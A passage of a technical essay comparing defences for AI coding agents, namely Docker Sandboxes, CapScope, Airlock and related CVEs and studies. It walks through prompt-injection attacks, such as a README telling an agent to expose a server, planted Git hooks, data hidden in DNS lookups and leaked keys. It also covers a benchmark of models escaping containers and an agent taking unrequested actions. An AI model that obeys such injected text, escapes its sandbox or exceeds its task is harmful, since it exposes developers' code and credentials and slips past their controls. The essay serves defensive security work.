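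An older page of Docker's documentation also warns that the proxy checks only the domain, so it has the same weakness with permitted sites as Claude Code's proxy. By November 2026, Docker had rules that could match the path of a web request, but they help only if someone writes them.

The proxy also keeps passwords and keys out of the virtual machine. According to Docker's *Architecture*, the agent gets only placeholders, and the proxy fills in the real keys. Claude Code's proxy can do the same with an experimental option.

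### Who can publish a port

The developer's browser can't reach a server in the sandbox until someone publishes the server's port. Docker's *Develop and test locally* explains that the developer does this by running a command on the host that links a host port to the sandbox port. According to Docker's *sbx ports*, the host port listens only on 127.0.0.1 unless the developer gives another address, which is a safer default than ordinary Docker containers have.

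The agent can't run this command because it has no access to the host's command line, whereas in Devin and Manus the model could publish a port with a single tool call. Injected text could still get an agent in Docker's sandbox to start a server on 0.0.0.0, but that alone wouldn't expose the server. A published port only works if the server listens on all addresses inside the sandbox, so developers need this setting too.

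Packages called kits, which set up an agent with tools, network rules and credentials, can now request a port too. According to Docker's release notes (2026), since version 0.51.0 a kit with the right permission can request a loopback port on the host, and the user has 45 seconds to approve. Since version 0.53.0, a kit can also be allowed to open such a port without a prompt, provided that Docker chooses the port number. The port closes when the sandbox stops.

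In August 2026, Docker also introduced a project file that can declare a sandbox's ports along with its other settings (Docker, 2026). This is convenient for a team, but a stranger's repository may come with its own list of ports, which users should read before starting the environment.

Web pages in the developer's browser can still reach a loopback port, so the server needs the checks that OpenCode and Cline lacked. Published ports reopen when the sandbox restarts. Before version 0.53.0, a restart could reopen an automatically numbered port even after the user had closed it. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes Docker Sandboxes* (2026), a list of the product's flaws, rates this flaw's severity at only 2.4 out of 10 because the port reopened only on its original address, normally loopback.

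### The Cursor attack inside a sandbox

Docker has described what would happen if someone repeated an attack on Cursor inside a Docker sandbox. The attack used CVE-2026-22708, the flaw that let injected text change what an approved command did. The sandbox helps only if Cursor's terminal runs inside it. The editor's window stays on the developer's computer and connects over SSH to the virtual machine, which contains the files, terminals and extensions.

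The injection still succeeds in a Docker Sandbox. The agent changes the environment without asking, the developer approves an ordinary Git command, and the attacker's program runs. The virtual machine changes what that program can reach.

| What the attacker tries next | On the developer's computer | In the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the SSH key file | Works | Fails, because the file isn't there |
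| Log in to another computer with the key | Works | Works through a forwarded login service, if the network rules allow the destination |
| Change the shell's startup file | Affects every new terminal | Affects only terminals in the sandbox |
| Send data out | Works by default | Works only for allowed destinations |

Docker notes that deleting a sandbox also removes any changed startup file in it. But a sandbox keeps its files when it stops and restarts, so until the developer deletes it, the attacker's code could run each time a new terminal opens there. That code could copy the project or use any credentials the developer adds later. Deleting the sandbox after the agent reads untrusted material is a simple precaution.

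Docker describes the outcome but doesn't publish a log of the run. Most of the outcome follows from the design, since a program can't copy a file that the virtual machine doesn't contain. The limit on sending data is less certain because it depends on the user's rules and on the proxy enforcing them correctly, which Claude Code's proxy twice failed to do.

Running the extensions in the sandbox also means the Python and Git extensions that Pillar exploited in Cursor would start their helper programs inside the virtual machine. A developer who opens the same project folder in an ordinary editor window on the host loses this protection.

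### What still crosses the boundary

By default, a sandbox started with Docker's usual command shares the current project folder with the host. The agent can change everything in the folder, and its changes appear on the host immediately. It can change Git hooks, build scripts and editor tasks, which the host may later run with the user's full permissions, as in Pillar's attacks. Changed hooks are especially easy to miss because they don't appear in Git's normal list of changes. Docker advises users to review the folder as they would a contribution from someone they don't trust.

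The agent can also reach files outside the project folder through hard links. A hard link gives one file two names, which may be in different folders. If a file already has one name inside the project and another outside it, the agent can read and change that file. Docker's file rules don't prevent this because they check the name inside the project.

**The SSH login service** holds the developer's keys on the host. Docker forwards it to the sandbox by default so that an agent can upload code. Any program in the sandbox can use the service to log in to servers or sign data with those keys, though it can't copy them. Network rules limit where the program can log in but don't limit signing, so a hostile program might be able to sign a code change that then appears to come from the developer. Users who don't need the service can turn forwarding off.

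**The shared skills store** is a folder on the host that holds skills, which are instructions and scripts that agents load for particular tasks. If one sandbox can write to the store, injected text can get the agent in that sandbox to change a skill that an agent in another sandbox later follows. In September 2026, Docker's documentation described the store as writable by default. By November it was read-only by default, although a diagram caption on one page still described the old setting. Existing sandboxes keep their earlier access until the user recreates them. Read-only access doesn't protect a sandbox from changes made by another sandbox that has write access.

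MCP servers that a developer installs locally run on the host, outside the virtual machine. If such a server can delete files or start containers, an agent in the sandbox may be able to use it to do so, and the containers would start through the host's Docker service. Running the MCP server in the sandbox is safer, as is choosing one whose tools can do little damage.

### Working on a cloned copy

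Docker's clone mode gives the agent a private copy of the project inside the virtual machine. The original is visible there but read-only, so the agent can't plant a hook in it or change its build files. The developer later fetches the agent's work through Git and decides whether to merge it.

This removes most of the danger from a shared folder, because the agent's files don't reach the host's programs until someone accepts them. It also makes review easier. Git doesn't transfer hooks when it fetches changes, and altered build scripts show up as ordinary changes. But a developer who merges a harmful script without reading it and then runs it on the host is no safer than with a shared folder.

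In clone mode, the agent can still read every file in the original folder, including files that Git ignores, where developers often keep passwords. It can also use the SSH login service and any allowed network destination. For code from a stranger, a sandbox with no host folder is safer. Docker has offered one since version 0.42.0.

The transfer back to the host has also had weaknesses. Until version 0.54.0, the host fetched the clone through a loopback port with no password, so other accounts on the same computer could read the project and its history. Docker now uses a socket that only the developer's account can open. From version 0.31.0 until 0.50.0, some of Docker's Git commands on the host also applied project settings that could start a program. An agent with write access to the original folder could plant such a setting, and the program would run on the host the next time the developer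 fetched from a clone. Pillar had found the same mistake in Cursor's Git extension.

### Flaws around the virtual machine

A project folder shared with the host is, by design, a path out of the virtual machine. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* advertises a private Docker service behind the virtual machine's boundary with "no path back to the host", which is too strong as a description of the whole product. Researchers have also found unintended paths to the host. By 12 November 2026, stack.watch listed 12 flaws for the year, with an average severity of 6.6.

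The two most serious vulnerabilities were in host programs that serve the sandbox. One program shares files with the virtual machine on a Mac, and the other relays connections to sockets in the project folder. Both could follow a symbolic link that the sandbox had changed and reach something outside the project folder. On a Mac, this could let hostile code read or change the user's other files and possibly run programs on the host. Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports severity scores of 9.4 and 8.7 and a fix for both in version 0.42.0 on 7 September. For people who couldn't update, Docker recommended clone mode with no other writable host folders.

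The relay checked the socket's location, then looked the socket up again by name when it connected, so the sandbox could change what the name pointed to in between. A safer design keeps a handle to the object it checked and uses that handle. Cursor made a different mistake with symbolic links by allowing a write after its check had failed.

Other flaws weakened limits that users had set. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) credits Sophie Lemos with finding that Docker didn't apply its network rules to name lookups. A program could therefore send data to an attacker by hiding it in the names it looked up. Version 0.33.0 fixed this. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), Robbe Van Roey of Aikido Security found that a host folder attached as read-only could remain writable. The record lists versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0 as affected.

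Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs also found a flaw in the proxy that protects keys. When a user approved a kit, Docker recorded which hosts could receive each key. On later runs, it checked only that the user had approved the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub, and didn't check the host. An update to the kit could therefore name an attacker's server, and the proxy would send the real key there without asking the user again. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that the flaw affected 13 services and that Docker released a fix in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. There was no confirmation of widespread abuse.

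Docker promotes its central log as a way to investigate attacks, but the log would have helped little here. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, it recorded only that Docker had allowed the connection, not that the proxy had added a key. The entry would have looked normal to anyone checking it afterwards.

As stack.watch describes them, the 12 flaws were in the software that passes files, connections and credentials into and out of the virtual machine, and none broke the separation of memory and processors that the virtual machine provides. Sharing less with the virtual machine would have prevented several of them. Strengthening the virtual machine itself would not have prevented any.

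### What an attacker has to break

gVisor falls between an ordinary container and Docker's microVM. It runs a substitute kernel as an ordinary program between the container and the host's kernel. Kata Containers is closer to Docker's design. It starts each container, or small group of containers, in a lightweight virtual machine but lets developers manage it with the usual container tools.

| Design | What hostile code has to get through to reach the host |
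|---|---|
| Plain container | The host's kernel, or a careless setting |
| gVisor | The substitute kernel, then the host's kernel through the limited set of requests that gVisor makes |
| Kata Containers | The container's limits and the virtual machine's kernel, then the virtualisation layer |
| Docker Sandboxes | The virtualisation layer, or a host program that serves the sandbox |

An attacker in Docker's sandbox doesn't need to defeat the virtual machine's kernel, because the agent already has administrator rights there. Kata can keep one more barrier by enforcing the container's own limits. But agents that build containers often need those limits relaxed, so that barrier may not last. The table covers only attacks on the isolation, not files left in a shared folder for the host to run.

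In 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere released SandboxEscapeBench, an open test of whether language models can escape containers. A model receives a command line in a container and has to read a file outside it. The researchers built known weaknesses into the containers, including careless settings, excessive privileges and kernel flaws, and put the containers inside an outer sandbox with no known weakness. They found that models could identify and exploit the weaknesses.

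This is good evidence against relying on a badly configured or outdated container. It doesn't show how often a model would escape from a patched one, because success in the test depends on a weakness being there. The test also measures ability rather than willingness, since the model is told to escape, whereas an attacker using prompt injection first has to get the agent to try.

### NVIDIA's nine controls

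NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, lists three mandatory and six recommended controls. The table compares them with a virtual machine alone and with Docker Sandboxes as of November 2026.

| Control | NVIDIA's rating | Does a microVM alone supply it? | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit outgoing connections | Mandatory | No | Yes, through the host proxy, if the allowed list is short |
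| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Yes, for files the host doesn't share | Mostly, except through hard links or a writable skills store |
| Block writes to configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | No | No in a shared folder; clone mode protects the host's originals |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Yes, for files the host doesn't share | Mostly, with the same exceptions and a readable skills store |
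| Sandbox the editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Only what runs inside it | Partly, since the editor's window and local MCP servers stay on the host |
| Use a separate kernel | Recommended | Yes | Yes |
| Ask the user each time an action would break the limits | Recommended | No | No, because a network rule stays in force after the user adds it |
| Keep secrets from the agent | Recommended | No, if the user puts them inside | Yes for keys that the proxy adds, but not for passwords in the project |
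| Stop code and secrets from building up in the sandbox | Recommended | No | Partly, since the user has to delete the sandbox |

By itself, a virtual machine supplies only one of the three mandatory controls, the block on writes outside the workspace. Docker adds the network limit but, in its usual mode, leaves configuration files writable. NVIDIA wants only the user to change these files, by hand, with no option to approve an agent's edit. That rule would have stopped several of Pillar's attacks.

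NVIDIA's demand for a new approval each time is harder to meet. A package installation may open hundreds of connections, and approving each one would bring back the approval fatigue that NVIDIA describes. It seems more practical to cover package registries with a short list of permanent network rules and keep individual approval for rare actions, such as publishing a port.

### Start-up time, memory and convenience

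The Captains essay compares the time taken to build the same website from scratch on the host and in a sandbox. The host took 1 minute 44.62 seconds and the sandbox 1 minute 28.58 seconds, about 15 percent less. The author attributes the difference to normal variation and concludes that the virtual machine adds almost no overhead. One published pair of times from one computer is weak support for that, although it suggests that a long build won't be dramatically slower in a sandbox.

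Starting a sandbox takes seconds, according to the same essay. For Docker's cloud version, which runs agents on Docker's own machines, Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026) repeats the company's claim that startup takes "low hundreds of milliseconds". Either delay is negligible for a task that lasts hours, but it matters more to someone who starts dozens of sandboxes a minute.

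Docker acknowledges that a virtual machine with its own Docker service uses more resources than a container, but its comparison gives no memory figure. Firecracker, another microVM system, starts in 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory, but according to the essay, those figures shouldn't be applied to Docker Sandboxes because Docker wrote its own microVM software. Sandboxes also don't share downloaded images, so five agents that need the same database image store five copies of it.

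Using the sandboxes also takes developers time. The essay describes 30 minutes spent finding out why a successful build still reported an error. The cause was an incompatibility with the virtual machine's memory settings on a Mac. Developers also have to publish ports, add network rules and review shared files. Someone who finds this tedious can choose the policy that allows connections to almost every host and keep the project folder writable. The agent would still have its own kernel, but injected text could get it to send the project's passwords to a stranger and leave a hook for the developer's machine to run.

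## CapScope and Airlock, two designs that limit the agent's actions

A virtual machine puts one boundary around the whole agent, but injected text can still make the agent do anything that boundary permits. CapScope, a research design from September 2026, gives each agent permission only for its own part of a task and checks every tool call in the harness. Airlock, from November, checks the agent's files and connections from a second virtual machine. Both are designed on the assumption that some injected text will always get past the model, and are meant to deny a hijacked model the authority to do harm.

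Security researchers have worked since the 1960s on capabilities, which are permissions that a program can't forge. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, applied capabilities to language models. One model plans the work from the user's request, and another reads outside text but can't call tools. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where data came from and checks permissions before each tool call. CaMeL's developers tested it on web and email tasks. This approach is harder to apply to coding, because an agent often can't plan a repair until it has read the code and the error messages.

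### How CapScope assigns permissions

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, describe CapScope, which they built on the open-source coding agent Pi. It trusts the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings. It treats everything from the project folder and all command output as untrusted, including rule files that the agent loads automatically. A task then goes as follows:

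1. Before the agent opens any file, a separate call to a language model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files. The model predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code in the harness checks the prediction and turns it into a fixed list of permissions. This list is the ceiling for the whole task.
3. The main agent gets its own permissions, which may only allow reading. When it delegates a step to a sub-agent, it requests permissions for that step, and the harness grants only those within the ceiling.
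4. Before each tool call, the harness looks up the permissions of the agent that made it. If none of them covers the call, the harness blocks it and tells the model.

The harness stores the permissions where the model can't read or change them. Text that the agent reads later can't expand these permissions, although a user can approve an extra one outside the chat. Progent, an earlier design, lets a language model propose new rules during the task and requires approval only for changes that loosen the rules.

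File names may be a weakness in the first step. The model that predicts the permissions reads every file name in the project, and Lee and colleagues found that a file name can carry injected text. Bouras and colleagues left this attack out of their tests.

In CapScope, a read or write permission applies to a folder and everything below it. CapScope resolves symbolic links before it compares a path with the permission, so a link inside the project doesn't by itself give access to a file elsewhere.

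Shell commands are harder to limit, because a single command can read secrets, change files and use the network. CapScope permits a command by its opening words, such as `pytest`, which runs Python tests. It checks each command in a line, so permission for `pytest` doesn't cover a second command on the same line. It also rejects lines that insert one command into another, a trick that bypassed Cursor's allowlist before version 1.3.

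This check has gaps. An agent can always run commands that CapScope classes as reading or navigating, such as `grep` and `ls`, even on files outside the folders it has permission to read. CapScope also ignores redirections, which send a command's output to a file, so an agent without write permission could still change a file through a permitted command. Bouras and colleagues rely on a sandbox underneath CapScope to handle both problems.

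### A README that asks for an open port

Suppose a developer asks for a fix to a failing test. Based on the request and the file names, CapScope permits reading the project, changing files in the source folder and running `pytest`. The main agent then reads the README, where a stranger has added an instruction to start the development server on 0.0.0.0 so that reviewers can check the result. The agent follows the instruction and proposes the command.

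The harness detects that the tool call would run a command and checks that command against the agent's permissions. The agent has no permission to run the server program, so the harness refuses and the port stays closed, whether or not anyone recognises the README as hostile. The model can try again or delegate the step, but no sub-agent can receive a permission outside the ceiling.

The outcome would be different if the developer had asked the agent to start the server and check the front page, because the ceiling would then include the server's start command. CapScope compares only the beginning of a command with the permission, so the agent could add an option that makes the server listen on every address. CapScope has permissions for reading, writing and running commands, but none for opening a port. Bouras and colleagues did not test this case, but it follows from how they define the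 check. A rule that permits only the exact command would be safer, as long as the project's files don't set the address the server listens on.

### CapScope's test results

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test. They planted an instruction to run one of the project's utilities or write to a project file. Either action would be reasonable in some other task but was unnecessary for the repair. The instruction appeared in one of five places: a README, a rule file called AGENTS.md, a skill file, a code comment or the test output. They counted an attack as successful if it left a marker on the disk.

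The researchers compared CapScope with three simpler arrangements, using 75 runs for each. Every run used the model qwen3.5-flash and the same four agents. A main agent coordinated the work, one sub-agent ran the tests, another changed the code and a third repeated the tests.

| What limited the agents | Attack succeeded | Bug fixed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the user's own access | 47 of 75 (63%) | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
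| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 (61%) | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One set of permissions for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 (44%) | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 (4%) | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list covered familiar dangers such as key files and download commands. It made almost no difference because the planted instructions were for ordinary work inside the project. Shared permissions helped more, but they had to let every agent change source files because one of them had to make the repair. With CapScope, the agent that read the hostile test output could run tests but couldn't edit the code.

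Under CapScope, the model still proposed the action planted by the injected text in 34 of the 75 runs, and the harness blocked it in nearly all of them. The unrestricted agents carried out the action in 47 runs, so they must have proposed it at least that often. The harness's check therefore explains most of the improvement but not all of it, because the model also proposed the action less often under CapScope.

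CapScope completed only four fewer repairs than the unrestricted agents, a difference that chance could easily produce. In two of its seven failures, the first step had left out a write permission that the repair needed. In two more, the agent that ran the tests found the right fix, but the fix never reached the agent that could apply it. The other three runs fixed the bug but hit the 15-minute time limit, so the researchers counted them as failures.

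The effect on run time was larger, with the mean more than doubling. A few very long runs account for part of that increase, since the median was 208 seconds. Models often repeated a blocked request, and a person watching could have stopped them.

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, which the main agent normally reads. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an attack can get through. The harness may grant a sub-agent more permission than its step requires, such as write access to a whole folder instead of one file. Injected text can also influence how the main agent describes a step, so that a sub-agent receives the permission the attacker wants. An attacker who knew about CapScope would therefore target the main agent. The researchers did not let an attacker revise the injected texts after a refusal, so a determined attacker may succeed more often than the measured 4 percent.

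None of the attacks through the other four places succeeded, but each place was tested in only 15 runs. If attacks through one of those places actually succeeded 18 percent of the time, 15 runs would still produce no successes about one time in 20. The experiment also used only one model and short tasks. A large reorganisation of a project would need many more permissions, so there would be more chances for the first step to get one wrong.

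### Airlock's second virtual machine

CapScope relies on the harness staying intact. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the attacker already controls everything in the agent's virtual machine, including its kernel. It places the rules in a second virtual machine. Both are confidential virtual machines, so the processor protects each one's memory from the other and from the host.

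Before the agent starts, the user lists the network destinations it may reach and the files it may read or write. The user also supplies any passwords and keys, which stay in the second machine. The agent's machine has no network or storage device that it can use independently. It can only send requests to the second machine, as in this example of a connection:

1. The agent tries to connect to a website. Software in its machine passes the request to the second machine.
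2. The second machine checks the destination and the type of web request against the user's list.
3. If the list permits the request, the second machine makes the connection through its own network card. It replaces the agent's placeholder with the real key where the user has allowed this.

The second machine checks file requests in a similar way. An attacker who takes over the agent's kernel can invent requests, but the second machine still checks them. Docker's proxy also runs outside the agent's virtual machine, but it runs on the host, which Airlock doesn't trust.

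Airlock would let the agent in the README example start its server on 0.0.0.0, but other computers would have no direct route to it because the agent's machine has no network card. A tunnel would work only if the user's list included the relay.

The second machine can also record file accesses and connections in an outside ledger where entries can be added but not changed. It delays each new HTTPS connection until the ledger has stored the record. The ledger helps investigators but doesn't stop a harmful connection that the rules permit.

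Abdollahi and colleagues give a security argument for Airlock's containment but did not test it with attacks, so there is no success rate to compare with CapScope's 4 percent. The argument depends on the processor, its firmware and the software in the second machine working correctly. That software includes a file server and a connection relay, the same kinds of component in which researchers found Docker's most serious flaws. A mistake in that software could give an attacker the real keys and an open network connection, though the attacker would still be inside a virtual machine.

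The researchers did measure speed, using the agent OpenClaw with the model GPT-6.1 Sol on 12 tasks. Airlock raised the mean time per task from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or to 95.0 seconds with the ledger. The agent spent most of that time waiting for the model, which obscures much of the slowdown. Local work alone took a third longer. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct, so we can't tell from this test whether the limits interfered with useful work.

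Airlock is also further from everyday use than CapScope. It needs an Arm security feature that no commercial chip offered when Abdollahi and colleagues wrote, so they measured its speed on a development board that imitated the feature in software.

### The gap between checking and acting

Both designs check an action before it happens, and something may change between the check and the action, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, a user approves a command that runs a script, but someone changes the script before the command starts, so the approval covers code that nobody reviewed. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125139 Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in OpenClaw, the agent that Abdollahi and colleagues used for their speed tests.

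The gap can also be between two parts of one product. CodeAnt AI's *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* reports a flaw in Claude Code on Macs involving a sandboxed command and the file-editing tool, which runs outside the sandbox. A project could cause the tool to overwrite a file that the sandbox had made off limits. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10.

Sometimes the approval request is misleading from the start. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a weakness in six coding assistants that let a hostile project use a symbolic link to make the agent reach a file outside the workspace. In several cases, the model's reasoning identified the dangerous file, but the approval request didn't show it to the user.

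Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI continue to trust a project folder after its files change. The vendors consider this intended behaviour. Asking the user again after every change would be tiresome, but a new hook or setting that starts a program seems a good reason to ask.

The usual fix is to check and use the same object. A harness can record a fingerprint of a script when the user approves it and refuse to run the script if the fingerprint has changed. For files, it can keep using the file it opened and checked, which is also the fix for the flaw in Docker's socket relay. When the agent opens a file, Airlock decides what the agent may do with it and applies that decision to the open file. CapScope resolves a path and then lets Pi's tool open it, so another program might be able to change a link in between.

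Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found that researchers have mostly studied these problems separately. The July survey sorts 39 papers into 17 categories, including five on isolation, six on access control and two on time of check to time of use. None of the isolation or access-control papers compared its defence with one from the other group on a shared test. These papers therefore don't show whether a sandbox or a permission system stops more attacks, or how much better the two work together.

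Rashidi also argues that papers on changing files and papers on changing MCP tools describe the same mistake without citing each other. A client may check a tool's description once and trust it on every later call, just as a harness may trust a file it checked earlier. Rashidi calls this "checked once and trusted forever". For files, a combination of three defences reduced the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12 to 8 percent in a 66-task test that Rashidi cites.

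CapScope and Airlock appeared after the survey. Bouras and colleagues compare permission systems with one another, and Abdollahi and colleagues compare the speed of two ways of isolating an agent. Nobody has yet run the same attacks against both kinds of defense, so the gap in the survey remains.

### Novee's findings on combined checks

Elad Meged of the security company Novee tested coding agents in the public repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, where the agents ran automatically on text from strangers. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that all three products had sensible checks, but these failed when one part of the product handed work to the next.

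In Anthropic's case, an agent read a pull request containing instructions from an outsider. The harness approved a command because it was read-only, and another part of the process then published the output, as it normally did. Each step was reasonable alone, but the combination exposed secrets. Anthropic fixed the flaws Meged reported and paid him for the reports, but he kept finding new routes. In the last round, the secrets leaked without a connection to an attacker's server.

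OpenAI's Codex had a similar problem with files. When stages of a job shared a workspace, later stages trusted the files earlier ones had written there. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that all three vendors released mitigations, but that organisations with similar default settings may still be at risk.

Google's flaw was simpler, because the harness didn't apply a rule its operator had set. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) explains that Gemini CLI ignored detailed command allowlists in a mode that skips approval. An operator who permitted one harmless command had in effect permitted every command. Google had recommended strict allowlists for automated jobs that read public bug reports, so people who followed its advice were exposed.

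The same advisory covers a second flaw, in which Gemini CLI automatically trusted the settings in a project folder when it ran unattended. The advisory has the maximum severity score of 10.0 and credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. Version 0.39.1 applies the allowlist and requires the operator to trust the folder explicitly.

Meged recommends checking trust again when a later stage uses something. A read-only command is safe if its output stays private, but needs a different decision if the output will appear on a public page. CapScope would not necessarily have stopped the leak in Anthropic's repository, because it doesn't track where information goes after an agent reads it. Airlock would have protected keys that stayed in its second machine, since the agent could have published only placeholders, but not a password in a file the agent could read, if the rules also let the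 agent post to the public page.

### What a permitted program can still do

The main objection to a permission check is that it approves a command without knowing everything the command will do. For example, `pytest` runs the project's own code, but CapScope checks only whether the agent may run the tests, not whether that code opens a port or reads a key file. An attacker could use injected text to make the agent that edits the code insert something harmful, which a different agent would later run as part of the tests, without either agent exceeding its permissions. Liu and colleagues had already got Cursor to plant harmful commands in a project's code.

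Bouras and colleagues accept this objection and say that CapScope needs a sandbox beneath it. Limits set by the operating system could stop a test from reading keys or connecting to a stranger's server. The sandbox also protects CapScope itself, because without one, a test that runs with the user's full access might be able to change the harness that holds the permissions.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes a more ambitious approach, checking the whole of each action before any of it runs. The model writes each action as a short Scala program. The compiler, which translates the program into a form the computer can run, rejects any action that uses a file, connection or tool not permitted at that point. A rejected action therefore can't leave work half done. LACUNA solved 76.0 percent of 392 tasks in a test of general agent work, about the same as an ordinary agent. But most coding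 tasks rely on existing installers, test programs and servers. If a LACUNA action may start one of those, the compiler can't check what it does next, so the agent still needs a sandbox.

The table shows how Airlock and CapScope without a sandbox would handle several requests from injected text. The entries are inferred from the two designs because neither group tested all of these requests.

| Request | CapScope | Airlock |
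|---|---|---|
| Start a server that the task doesn't need | Refuses the command | Lets it run, but outsiders have no direct route to it |
| Make a permitted server listen on every address | Allows it if the permission covers the start of the command | Lets it run, but outsiders have no direct route to it |
| Open a tunnel | Refuses the command unless a permission covers it | Blocks the connection unless the relay is on the list |
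| Change source code while running tests | Refuses the editing tool, but a permitted command could still make the change | Allows it if the agent's machine may write to that file |
| Run harmful code hidden in the tests | Allows it if the agent may run tests | Runs it within the file and network limits |
| Send project files to a permitted website | Allows it through a permitted command | Allows it if the rules permit that type of request |

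Airlock applies the same limits to everything on the agent's machine, so it doesn't distinguish between a sub-agent that runs tests and one that edits code. CapScope does distinguish between them, but it can't control a program once the program is running. The two would work well together. A developer could get some of the same benefit today by combining a permission check with Claude Code's Linux sandbox or a microVM.

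Even CapScope and Airlock together would not block the last request in the table, because the agent may need that website for its work. Permissions also don't show whether the user wants a particular action now. Rashidi cites a test in which Claude Code took unrequested actions in up to 17.1 percent of runs after researchers removed a sentence stating the limits of the task. The rate was zero with that sentence in place. Those runs involved no attacker, and the agent had permission for everything it did.
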